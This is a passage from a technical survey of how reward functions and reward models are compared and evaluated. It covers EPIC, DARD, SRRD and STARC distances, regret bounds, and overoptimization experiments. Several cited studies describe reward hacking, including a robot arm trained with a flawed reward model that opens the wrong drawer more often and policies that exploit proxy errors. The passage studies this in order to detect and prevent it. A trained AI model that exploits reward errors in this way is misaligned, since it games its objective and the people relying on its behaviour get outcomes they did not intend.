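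*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such link. It studies systems in which a language model writes a reward as computer code, trains policies on it and revises the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the reward supplied with the environment, on ten robot-arm tasks and four movement tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods produced rewards with a distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But distance was almost unrelated to how well the trained policies performed, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the movement tasks. If smaller distances had gone with better performance, both correlations would have been clearly negative.

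There are several possible reasons. The coverage came only from competent policies, as it did when EPIC missed Mirage. The comparison included only the best reward from each round, so very bad rewards, which EPIC separates most easily, were mostly absent. The performance score measured task success or a physical quantity such as distance traveled, not return under the supplied reward. EPIC also ignores shaping by design, but shaping can determine how much a policy learns in a limited number of steps. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can therefore have an EPIC distance of 0 and still produce quite different policies.

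### DARD: using the environment's dynamics

EPIC's use of impossible transitions is harmless for a reward written as a formula, but not for a learned reward, which has never been trained on such transitions and may give them arbitrary scores. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to solve this problem. It uses a different canonical reward:

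C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the Pearson distance is computed as before. Only the last term can still contain impossible transitions, because S″ follows from s′ rather than S′, but S′ and S″ are usually close together.

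Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent avoids moving obstacles, and Reacher, where it controls a robotic arm. In Bouncing Balls, under random coverage, a reward learned by regression had a DARD distance of 0.028 but an EPIC distance of 0.690, even though a policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. When they trained the same kind of model on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, which is strong evidence that the impossible transitions had caused the large distance.

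In Reacher, policies trained on the regression reward earned an average of 82, while those trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 33. EPIC ranked the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), while DARD ranked it farther away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD still ranked the regression reward closer when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics.

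DARD is less general than EPIC because it assumes that the environment will work the same way in deployment. It also does badly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. This happened in PointMaze, where a regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making each time step five times longer, so that rewards differed more between neighboring transitions, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

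### SRRD: comparing rewards with few transitions

Both distances also need many transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If a dataset records rewards only for the transitions that occurred, most of the values needed for EPIC's averages are missing, and the shaping no longer cancels.

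*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) demonstrated this with eight states and 1,000 randomly shaped versions of one reward. With all transitions available, EPIC gave a chosen transition the same canonical reward in every version. The standard deviation of the canonical rewards was 2.8 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing.

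Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds four more averages to the canonical reward. These cancel the leftover shaping and rely mainly on transitions likely to be in the data. They proved that SRRD's worst-case error from leftover shaping, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the data is missing few of the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics.

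They then took samples from pairs of equivalent rewards, for which the correct distance is 0. In a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls, the SRRD distance approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighboring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than a plain correlation that did not remove shaping.

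A second experiment used each distance to identify which agent a reward came from, by comparing it with rewards from known agents. The 28 tests covered seven domains, including grids, the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. These experiments show that SRRD can be used to identify similar rewards from limited data, but they did not test whether it predicts the regret of a trained policy.

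## Can a reward distance bound regret from both sides?

A small EPIC distance guarantees low regret, but a large one does not imply high regret. Skalse and colleagues proved that another class of distances, which they called STARC, bounds regret from both sides if the environment is fixed and has finitely many states and actions.

### Soundness and completeness

Their results concern a stricter kind of regret than policy regret. Suppose training moves an agent from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the proxy reward rises or stays the same. The true reward may still fall. The worst-case regret, W, is the largest possible fall as a share of the attainable range:

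W = largest value of (J(π₁) − J(π₂)) / (max J − min J)

Here J is computed under the true reward, and π₁ and π₂ can be any two policies for which the proxy scores π₂ at least as high as π₁. Policy regret is the case where π₁ is the best policy under the true reward and π₂ is the best under the proxy, so it cannot exceed W. W also covers training that starts from a mediocre policy or stops early.

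Policy regret and W can differ greatly. A proxy that ranks the best of a hundred responses first and reverses the order of the rest has a policy regret of 0. But a policy that moves from the second-best response to the worst raises the proxy reward while losing almost all of the true reward, so W is close to 1.

A distance d is sound if some constant U guarantees that W is at most U × d, and complete if some positive constant L guarantees that W is at least L × d. The same constants have to work for every pair of rewards in the environment. With a distance that has both properties,

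L × d ≤ W ≤ U × d

A reward distance is sound if a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret. It is complete if a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies has high regret, though training may not produce that pair.

### Redistributing reward over next states

A complete distance must be zero whenever two rewards rank all policies in the same order, because W is then zero. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

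EPIC does not remove redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for reaching the first state and 0 for the second, while another gives 5 for either. The action's expected reward is 5 under both, and the agent can't control which state follows, so the difference cannot affect the ranking of policies. Changing the reward for a transition that never happens cannot affect the ranking either.

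### Building a STARC distance

A STARC distance takes three steps. The first is canonicalization, which removes shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues' main example is value-adjusted levelling:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the next state, sampled from the environment's transition probabilities for action a in state s. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the reward R for an agent that follows a fixed policy. This can be any policy, including one that acts at random.

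Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the two V terms remove shaping. Adding shaping with potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, so the V terms cancel the shaping in R. In the earlier example of three rooms with potentials of 0, 5 and 10, suppose the reward consists only of shaping and the fixed policy walks to room C and stays there. V is then 0 in room A, −5 in room B and −10 in room C. The move from A to B earns 4.5, so its canonical reward is 4.5 − 0 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. The other moves also have a canonical reward of 0.

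The canonical reward is how much an agent gains by taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage. Estimating it requires samples from the environment, but does not require optimizing a policy for the reward.

The second step, normalization, divides the canonical reward by its size to remove scale. The size can be the sum of the absolute values, the square root of the sum of squares, or the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. The third step measures the distance between the two normalized rewards, which can also be done in several ways.

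Skalse and Abate use one version as their standard. For each of the two rewards being compared, they consider all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, take the one with the smallest sum of squares, and scale it to length 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

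### Why regret depends on an angle

The proofs treat policies and rewards geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it makes each possible transition, giving later visits less weight according to the discount factor. The policy's expected return is the sum of these weighted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A policy is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per transition, and a reward is a direction in that space. The return measures how far the point lies in that direction.

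The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat sides. In a one-step problem with three responses, the shape is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. Changing the reward in a direction perpendicular to the triangle adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot affect how the policies rank. In a problem with many steps, shaping and redistribution are the changes of this kind, and canonicalization removes them.

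Only the angle between the two rewards within the solid remains. If the angle is zero, any change of policy that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Otherwise, the policy can move at right angles to the proxy so that the true reward falls while the proxy stays constant. The loss is proportional to the sine of the angle. At 10 degrees, for example, this move loses 17% as much true reward as a move of the same length directly against the true reward.

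The solid always has room for some sideways movement, so any nonzero angle allows some regret, which gives completeness. Because the solid is also finite, the possible regret shrinks to zero as the angle does, which gives soundness. Every STARC distance matches this angle up to constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁, and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ can be at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. They conclude that their work essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards. The result is strong for theory, because a proof that one such distance goes to zero applies to all of them. In practice, though, the factors can be large. With L₁ = 0.1 and U₂ = 20, d₁ could be up to 200 times d₂, and the two could rank the same reward models differently.

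### Why EPIC fails both tests

Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC is neither sound nor complete under these definitions. To see why, suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and whichever it presses, a coin toss sends it upstairs or downstairs. The true reward function gives 10 for arriving upstairs and −10 for arriving downstairs, plus 1 for pressing left and −1 for pressing right. The proxy gives the same rewards for the coin toss but swaps the rewards for the two buttons.

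An agent that optimizes the proxy always presses right, which is the worst policy under the true reward, so its regret is 1. Yet the EPIC distance is only 0.10, because the coin toss accounts for most of the variation in both rewards. With uniform coverage, their correlation is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98. If the coin-toss reward were 100 instead of 10, the distance would fall to 0.01 and the regret would still be 1. No constant U works for all such pairs, so EPIC is not sound. A STARC distance averages over the coin toss, leaving only the button rewards. These are opposite in the two reward functions, so the distance is the maximum.

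This is consistent with EPIC's own regret bound, which is proportional to the overall size of the true reward. That size includes the payments for the coin toss, which the agent cannot influence. Raising those payments from 10 to 100 shrinks the distance but increases the size of the reward, leaving the bound unchanged. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with what the agent could have gained or lost, which in this example depends only on the buttons.

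The example also shows why EPIC is not complete. Suppose the proxy agrees with the true reward about the buttons but reverses the rewards for the coin toss. The two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, yet their EPIC distance is 0.995. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for any reward, redistribution alone can produce two equivalent rewards with an EPIC distance as close to 1 as desired.

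DARD uses the environment's dynamics but is not complete either, because one of its terms can still include impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards are zero for every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies earn the same return under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive.

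### The case for EPIC

Changing the environment in the coin-toss example can swap the two proxies' regrets. Suppose someone rewires the buttons so that left always takes the agent upstairs and right always takes it downstairs. The first proxy, which had a regret of 1, now favors left, as the true reward does, and has a regret of 0. The second proxy, which was equivalent to the true reward, now favors right and has a regret of 1. EPIC's distances of 0.10 and 0.995 match these new regrets well, while STARC distances computed before the change would rank the proxies in the wrong order.

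Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where the developer does not know how the environment will work in deployment. It is unfair to judge EPIC by completeness in those cases, because no distance can bound regret from below in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can compute a STARC distance with the new environment's dynamics, and that samples from that environment are enough. This works if the new environment is available for testing. If it isn't, EPIC has an advantage because it doesn't depend on the dynamics.

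One of their objections applies even when rewards are compared across environments. Suppose two reward functions give reward only when the agent presses a button in one of two rooms. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in the room and 0.1 if it moves to the other, while the second gives 0.1 for staying and 1 for moving. In any given environment, each press has a fixed positive expected reward under either function, so policies score higher under both if they press the button often and early. The two functions therefore rank policies identically in every environment, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

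Both kinds of distance also assume that the discount factor is known. Suppose a change to the reward adds 90 to one move and subtracts 100 from the next. With γ = 0.9, the two changes cancel. With γ = 0.95, they lower the discounted return by 5, which may be enough to change the best policy. Skalse and Abate use a change of this form to show that two rewards can be equivalent under one discount factor but rank policies differently under another, however close the two factors are.

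### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances track regret in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards using 223 measures, most of which combined a canonicalization method, a normalization method and a distance function. They calculated regret from optimal policies, averaging the loss from optimizing each reward in place of the other.

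| What the distance removes | Measure of size and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scale only | Squares | 0.618 |
| Scale and shaping (EPIC) | Squares | 0.778 |
| Scale and shaping (DARD) | Squares | 0.782 |
| Scale and shaping (EPIC's canonical reward) | Squares, weighted by transition probability | 0.823 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC) | Squares | 0.856 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC) | Absolute values | 0.873 |
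| Shaping and redistribution, but not scale | Squares | 0.146 |

With the same measures of size and distance, the STARC canonicalization did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons. Much of this advantage seems to come from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen. In these environments an action could realistically lead to only about 5 of the 32 states, but EPIC gives the other 27 the same weight as those 5. Weighting transitions by their probability closed more than half the gap between EPIC and the STARC distance that, like EPIC, uses squares. The best measure, at 0.876, was a non-STARC measure that subtracted the same values as STARC but used this weighting instead of averaging over next states.

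Correlations with regret also varied among the STARC distances, from 0.71 to 0.87, although all of them are sound and complete. The theorems therefore don't show which one predicts regret best.

These results favor STARC when the dynamics are known, but the test was easy in some respects. The rewards were random numbers, whereas a learned reward tends to have systematic errors. The researchers also created the pairs by moving from one random reward toward another in 16 steps, because two unrelated random rewards are almost always far apart. The resulting wide range of distances makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among the reward models developers usually have to choose from, which are all fairly good.

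### An estimate of 0.9 for a true distance of 0

Larger environments require estimates from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, a simulated robotic arm that has to touch a target, using a distance that runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. Unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart. They compared four rewards with the true one:

| Reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
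| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 because that reward is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which cannot cancel out because the distance adds up the sizes of the differences. The noise probably also explains why the estimate for the negative reward is below 2. Independent errors in two rewards make them look less related, which moves any estimate toward 1.41.

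They consider the estimates good enough to rank rewards. But a developer who got a distance of 0.90 could not tell whether the reward was flawed or the estimate was noisy, and could not use the regret bound to show that the reward was safe to optimize.

### The one-step case for language models

When a language model gives one response to a prompt and stops, these distances become much simpler. There is no next state over which to redistribute reward, so the main objection to EPIC disappears. Only the offset for each prompt remains to be removed, and value-adjusted levelling does this by subtracting each prompt's mean reward:

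C(R)(prompt, response) = R(prompt, response) − average R over responses to that prompt

The average is over the responses of some fixed policy, such as the language model before training. If a reward model gives two equally likely responses scores of 3 and 5 on one prompt, and 10 and 12 on another, the canonical scores are −1 and 1 for both prompts.

Normalization then divides the scores for all prompts by the same number. A reward model that exaggerates the score gaps on some prompts is therefore at a positive distance from the true reward, even if it ranks every response correctly. The exaggerated gaps don't affect best-of-n sampling, but they can affect PPO with a KL penalty, because larger gaps on a prompt justify moving further from the starting policy there.

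For a single prompt, the Pearson distance used by EPIC is also a STARC distance. The table shows this distance for the three proxies from the hundred-response example. Every response has equal weight, and each proxy's scores run from 1 to 100 in the order of its ranking.

| Proxy | Accuracy | Pearson distance | Policy regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response on top, rest correct | 98% | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
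| Best response at the bottom, rest correct | 98% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Best response on top, rest reversed | 2% | 0.99 | 0 | Over 0.99 |

The first two proxies have the same distance, but optimizing the first leads to very high regret, while optimizing the second leads to almost none. Completeness allows this because it concerns the worst pair of policies. Under the second proxy, switching from the best response to the worst raises the proxy reward slightly while taking the true reward from its highest value to its lowest.

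A distance of 0.17 looks small for a worst-case regret of 1, and the constant U makes the two compatible. Here U has to be at least 1/0.17, or about 5.8. It also grows with the number of possible responses. If N responses have evenly spaced scores and the proxy moves only the worst one to the top, the Pearson distance is

√(3 / (N + 1))

With a million responses, the distance is 0.0017, but the policy that maximizes the proxy still has a regret of 1. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens, so U would have to be more than 10²³. The theorem would still hold, but its bound would be too loose to guarantee anything at any distance we could measure.

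Another STARC distance has a much smaller constant. For a single prompt, we normalize each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by the gap between its highest and lowest scores. The distance is the largest difference between the two normalized rewards on any one response, so a policy's average score under one differs from its average under the other by at most this distance. Regret compares two policies, so W is at most twice the distance, however many responses there are. For the first proxy the distance is 1, which correctly signals danger.

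But this distance depends on the single response that the reward model misjudges most, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. Searching for responses that the reward model overrates is much the same task as optimizing a policy against it. The distance is therefore very hard to measure, although it gives a strong guarantee. An average over responses can be estimated from a sample, but it gives only a weak guarantee.

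Both distances also require the true reward, which nobody has for all possible texts. Canonicalization needs each prompt's average true reward, which means grading many responses to every prompt, but annotators usually only compare pairs. The most important responses are the ones the optimized policy will write, and these may not exist when developers choose the reward model.

Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when no true reward is available, which is to measure the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data and look for groups that are close together. They argue that a larger group is more likely to be right because several methods produced similar results. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share training data, because they may have the same errors.

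## How is the loss from optimizing the wrong reward measured?

To measure policy regret, researchers first have to optimize a policy for the reward model, so the result depends on how hard they optimize the policy and who judges it.

### The rollout method

The basic procedure, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method, is to train a policy on the learned reward and then examine recorded runs of that policy, called rollouts. This method can mislead in two ways.

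If training fails, even a good reward can produce a bad policy. Researchers usually check for this by training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and starting point. If that policy also does badly, the training is probably at fault. Without a true reward, researchers can still compare reward models by keeping everything else the same. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a language model on each of four reward models with identical prompts and settings, then grades the results with evaluators independent of all four. This can show which reward model worked best, but if all four policies did badly, it would not show whether the reward models or the training was at fault.

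A bad reward looks good if the test never includes a situation where the reward is wrong. For example, the agent that had learned the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C had a regret of 0 until A became unreachable. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward with a similar problem in a simple grid. Adding a second goal distorted the reward's scores, but the reward still produced a good policy.

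This error is especially likely when researchers judge a reward by the policy that trained alongside it, as the AIRL rewards in PointMaze showed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run. While a policy was training, they fitted reward models to synthetic preferences between clips of its behavior. They then froze each reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch. Giving the original policy more training between rounds of feedback improved that policy but made the new ones worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward models guided untrained policies poorly because the feedback had come to cover mostly good behavior.

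Training for longer can also expose a fault in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward.

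An evaluation that measures only success can miss a reward model's fault even when the fault affects the policy's behavior. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot's behavior. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, which alone would suggest that Robometer worked, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% with Robometer, compared with 10% for training on task completion.

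Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most failed runs made little progress and scored low, but opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. Developers can look for such faults before training by scoring runs of the starting policy and comparing the average score of each kind of failure with the rest. This check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, but it can only find failures that the starting policy already makes, and someone has to identify them.

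### Regret within a KL budget

In the hundred-response example, the proxy that put the worst response on top was nearly as good as the true reward at n = 4 and worse than a random choice at n = 100. A regret figure therefore means little without the amount of optimization. Wen and colleagues define regret for a policy π by comparing it only with policies whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below a limit λ:

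regret = (best J within λ − J(π)) / (best J within λ − worst J within λ)

J is again the expected return under the true reward. This version measures how much true return is lost by optimizing the proxy within a given distance of the starting policy. It excludes any return that only policies beyond that limit could achieve.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16, whatever the reward model or language model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among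 the n samples, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of one-word answers.

### The normalized drop ratio

Since the best and worst policies for a language model are unknown, Wen and colleagues use a simpler measure, the normalized drop ratio (NDR). They optimize the starting policy π₀ twice with the same settings, once for the proxy, which gives π, and once for the true reward, which gives π*. Then

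NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀))

A ratio of 1 means that using the proxy lost none of the possible gain, 0 means that optimizing it brought no true improvement, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse. Wen and colleagues use the ratio as a stand-in for regret, although a higher ratio means less regret. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives the share of the possible gain that was lost.

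The table applies both measures to the proxy that ranks the worst of the hundred responses highest. The regret column uses best-of-n selection by the true reward in place of the best policy within the budget, and best-of-n selection by the negative of the true reward in place of the worst.

| n | KL from the formula | Regret within the budget | Normalized drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
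| 10 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.64 | −0.28 |

Between n = 4 and n = 10, the results of selecting by the proxy improve, but both measures get worse because the results of selecting by the true reward improve faster. Regret can therefore rise well before overoptimization begins.

Using the same algorithm for both policies removes some of the effect of poor training, since a weak optimizer hurts both. But if training on the true reward barely helps, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. The ratio can also exceed 1, because π* is only the policy that training happened to find. If task success is the true reward in the drawer experiment, Robometer's ratio is 10.2/13.9, or 0.73. Luo and colleagues also tested a repaired version that rescored each run with the objects not named in the instruction put back in place, so moving the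 wrong drawer earned nothing. Its ratio is 14.1/13.9, or 1.01. The 0.73 reflects the lost task success but not the increase in wrong-drawer failures. The ratio would reflect that increase only if the true reward penalized those failures more than others.

### Gold reward models and overoptimization curves

All these measures need the true reward of a trained policy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in its place. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies for the proxies and scored those policies with the gold model.

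With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the rise and fall of the gold score, measured as a gain over the starting policy, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the largest possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

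In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Regret at a fixed KL is therefore useful for comparing reward models under one optimization method, but not for comparing methods. In the same experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

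Gao and colleagues' labels had no noise, whereas human annotators often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They also trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds and optimized for the lowest of the five scores. With best-of-n, this eliminated overoptimization up to n = 12,500. With PPO, the ensemble also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, while a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. So some of the errors that policies exploit seem to be specific to one training run. An ensemble gives less protection against errors that all its members share. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the training data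 encouraged this, retraining with another seed might not remove it.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. They tested the predicted gains with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The peak gold score closely tracked the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxies). The logarithm itself fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They reweighted or selected from existing responses, so it is not yet known whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same law.

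*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the gold and proxy curves in a single number, which is easier to compare. This number, the degree of overoptimization, is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve, so it is 0 when the curves coincide. It covers a whole range of optimization instead of a single n, but it required more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the full distributions of scores, because comparing mean scores misses disagreements about the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training.

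### Who judges the trained policy

A gold reward model can score millions of responses without human labor, but this still takes a lot of computation. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The main weakness is that the gold model's own errors count as correct. If it scores long answers too highly, the proxies will learn to do the same from its labels, and a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve. Such experiments measure how well one model imitates another, which may be easier than imitating people. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to keep the task difficult.

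Checkable answers avoid this bias. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and a simulator can record which drawer opened. These checks are objective and easy to run, but they cover only some tasks and some aspects of quality. For example, a correct solution with a confusing explanation gets full marks.

Kim and colleagues used both judges on the same mathematics problems. They calculated how well each of 16 ways of testing reward models predicted the degree of overoptimization, once with a gold model as the judge and once with correct answers. The two sets of r² values differed by less than 0.01 for one language model and by at most 0.11 for another. The gold model was therefore a reasonable substitute for correct answers, but Kim and colleagues had chosen it because it was the best at selecting answers to such problems. No comparable check is available for tasks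 without correct answers, where researchers most need a gold model.

Human votes come closest to measuring what developers want to know, and LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* used 12,190 of them to compare policies trained with nine reward models. But collecting votes is too expensive for most experiments. Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead because plotting a whole curve means measuring many small differences, each of which requires many votes. Votes can also contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

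Many researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the judge grades responses against written rubrics. A language model judge costs much less than human votes but has the same weakness as a gold model. If it shares the reward model's biases, it will give high scores to a policy that exploits them.

### Scoring a reward by how it ranks existing policies

Another way to limit policy training is to test whether a reward ranks existing behavior correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the rank correlation between a person's ordering of sets of runs and the ordering implied by the reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it because training policies for long tasks is resource-intensive, and argues that it tests how a reward ranks all runs and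 not just the best ones. This can be a drawback for predicting regret, because optimization favors the runs that the reward ranks highest. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that, in a racing game, the coefficient needed about 100 preferences before it predicted preferences between trained agents comfortably better than chance.

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, build a longer ranking from pairs of preferred and rejected runs. Their method assumes that an expert produced the preferred runs and works as follows:

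1. Estimate from the preferred runs how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a starting policy to imitate the rejected runs.
3. Make the actions with higher estimated values more probable, and repeat this to produce a chain of policies that ends at the expert.
4. Run every policy in the chain from the same starting states, and rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward.
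5. Calculate the rank correlation between this order and the order of the chain.

The result, averaged over the starting states, is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It is 1 if the candidate reward puts the policies in the right order and −1 if it reverses that order. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the estimated values are exact, each policy in the chain is better than the last under the unknown true reward. The method involves training policies, but the same chain can be used to evaluate any number of candidate rewards.

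The tests used DoorKey, where an agent fetches a key to open a door, and HalfCheetah. The candidate rewards included the true reward plus a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal.

| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
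| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The older coefficient could detect only the useless rewards because it compared just two levels of behavior. PPAC separated the flawed rewards from the true one and did not penalize shaping. An estimated STARC distance did worse here, even though it had access to the true reward. In HalfCheetah, it placed the shaped reward farther from the true one than it placed the reward with a small bonus.

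But Wang and colleagues did not train policies on the five candidates, so the results do not show that PPAC predicts regret. They acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for behavior that the supplied runs cover. For example, the hundred-response proxy can have a PPAC of 1 even though a policy that maximizes it always gives the worst response. This happens if the chain starts with a policy that chooses responses at random and later policies increasingly favor better ones, because the worst response then becomes rarer at every step and the proxy's average score rises throughout.

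### Selection regret

Researchers usually judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with the results of training. A developer who needs one reward model has a narrower question: how much would be lost by choosing the one that the metric ranks first? This loss is the selection regret:

selection regret = result of the best candidate − result of the candidate the metric ranks first

Suppose there are five reward models, and the result for each is the normalized drop ratio of a policy trained on it.

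| Reward model | Result after training | Rank by metric X | Rank by metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0.60 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.10 | 5 | 2 |

Metric X has a rank correlation of 0.7 with the results, but it selects C, for a selection regret of 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Metric Y has a correlation of 0 but selects A, for a selection regret of 0. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.31, so X is hardly better than chance for this purpose. X's correlation is high because it orders the other four correctly, which doesn't help a developer who will train on C.

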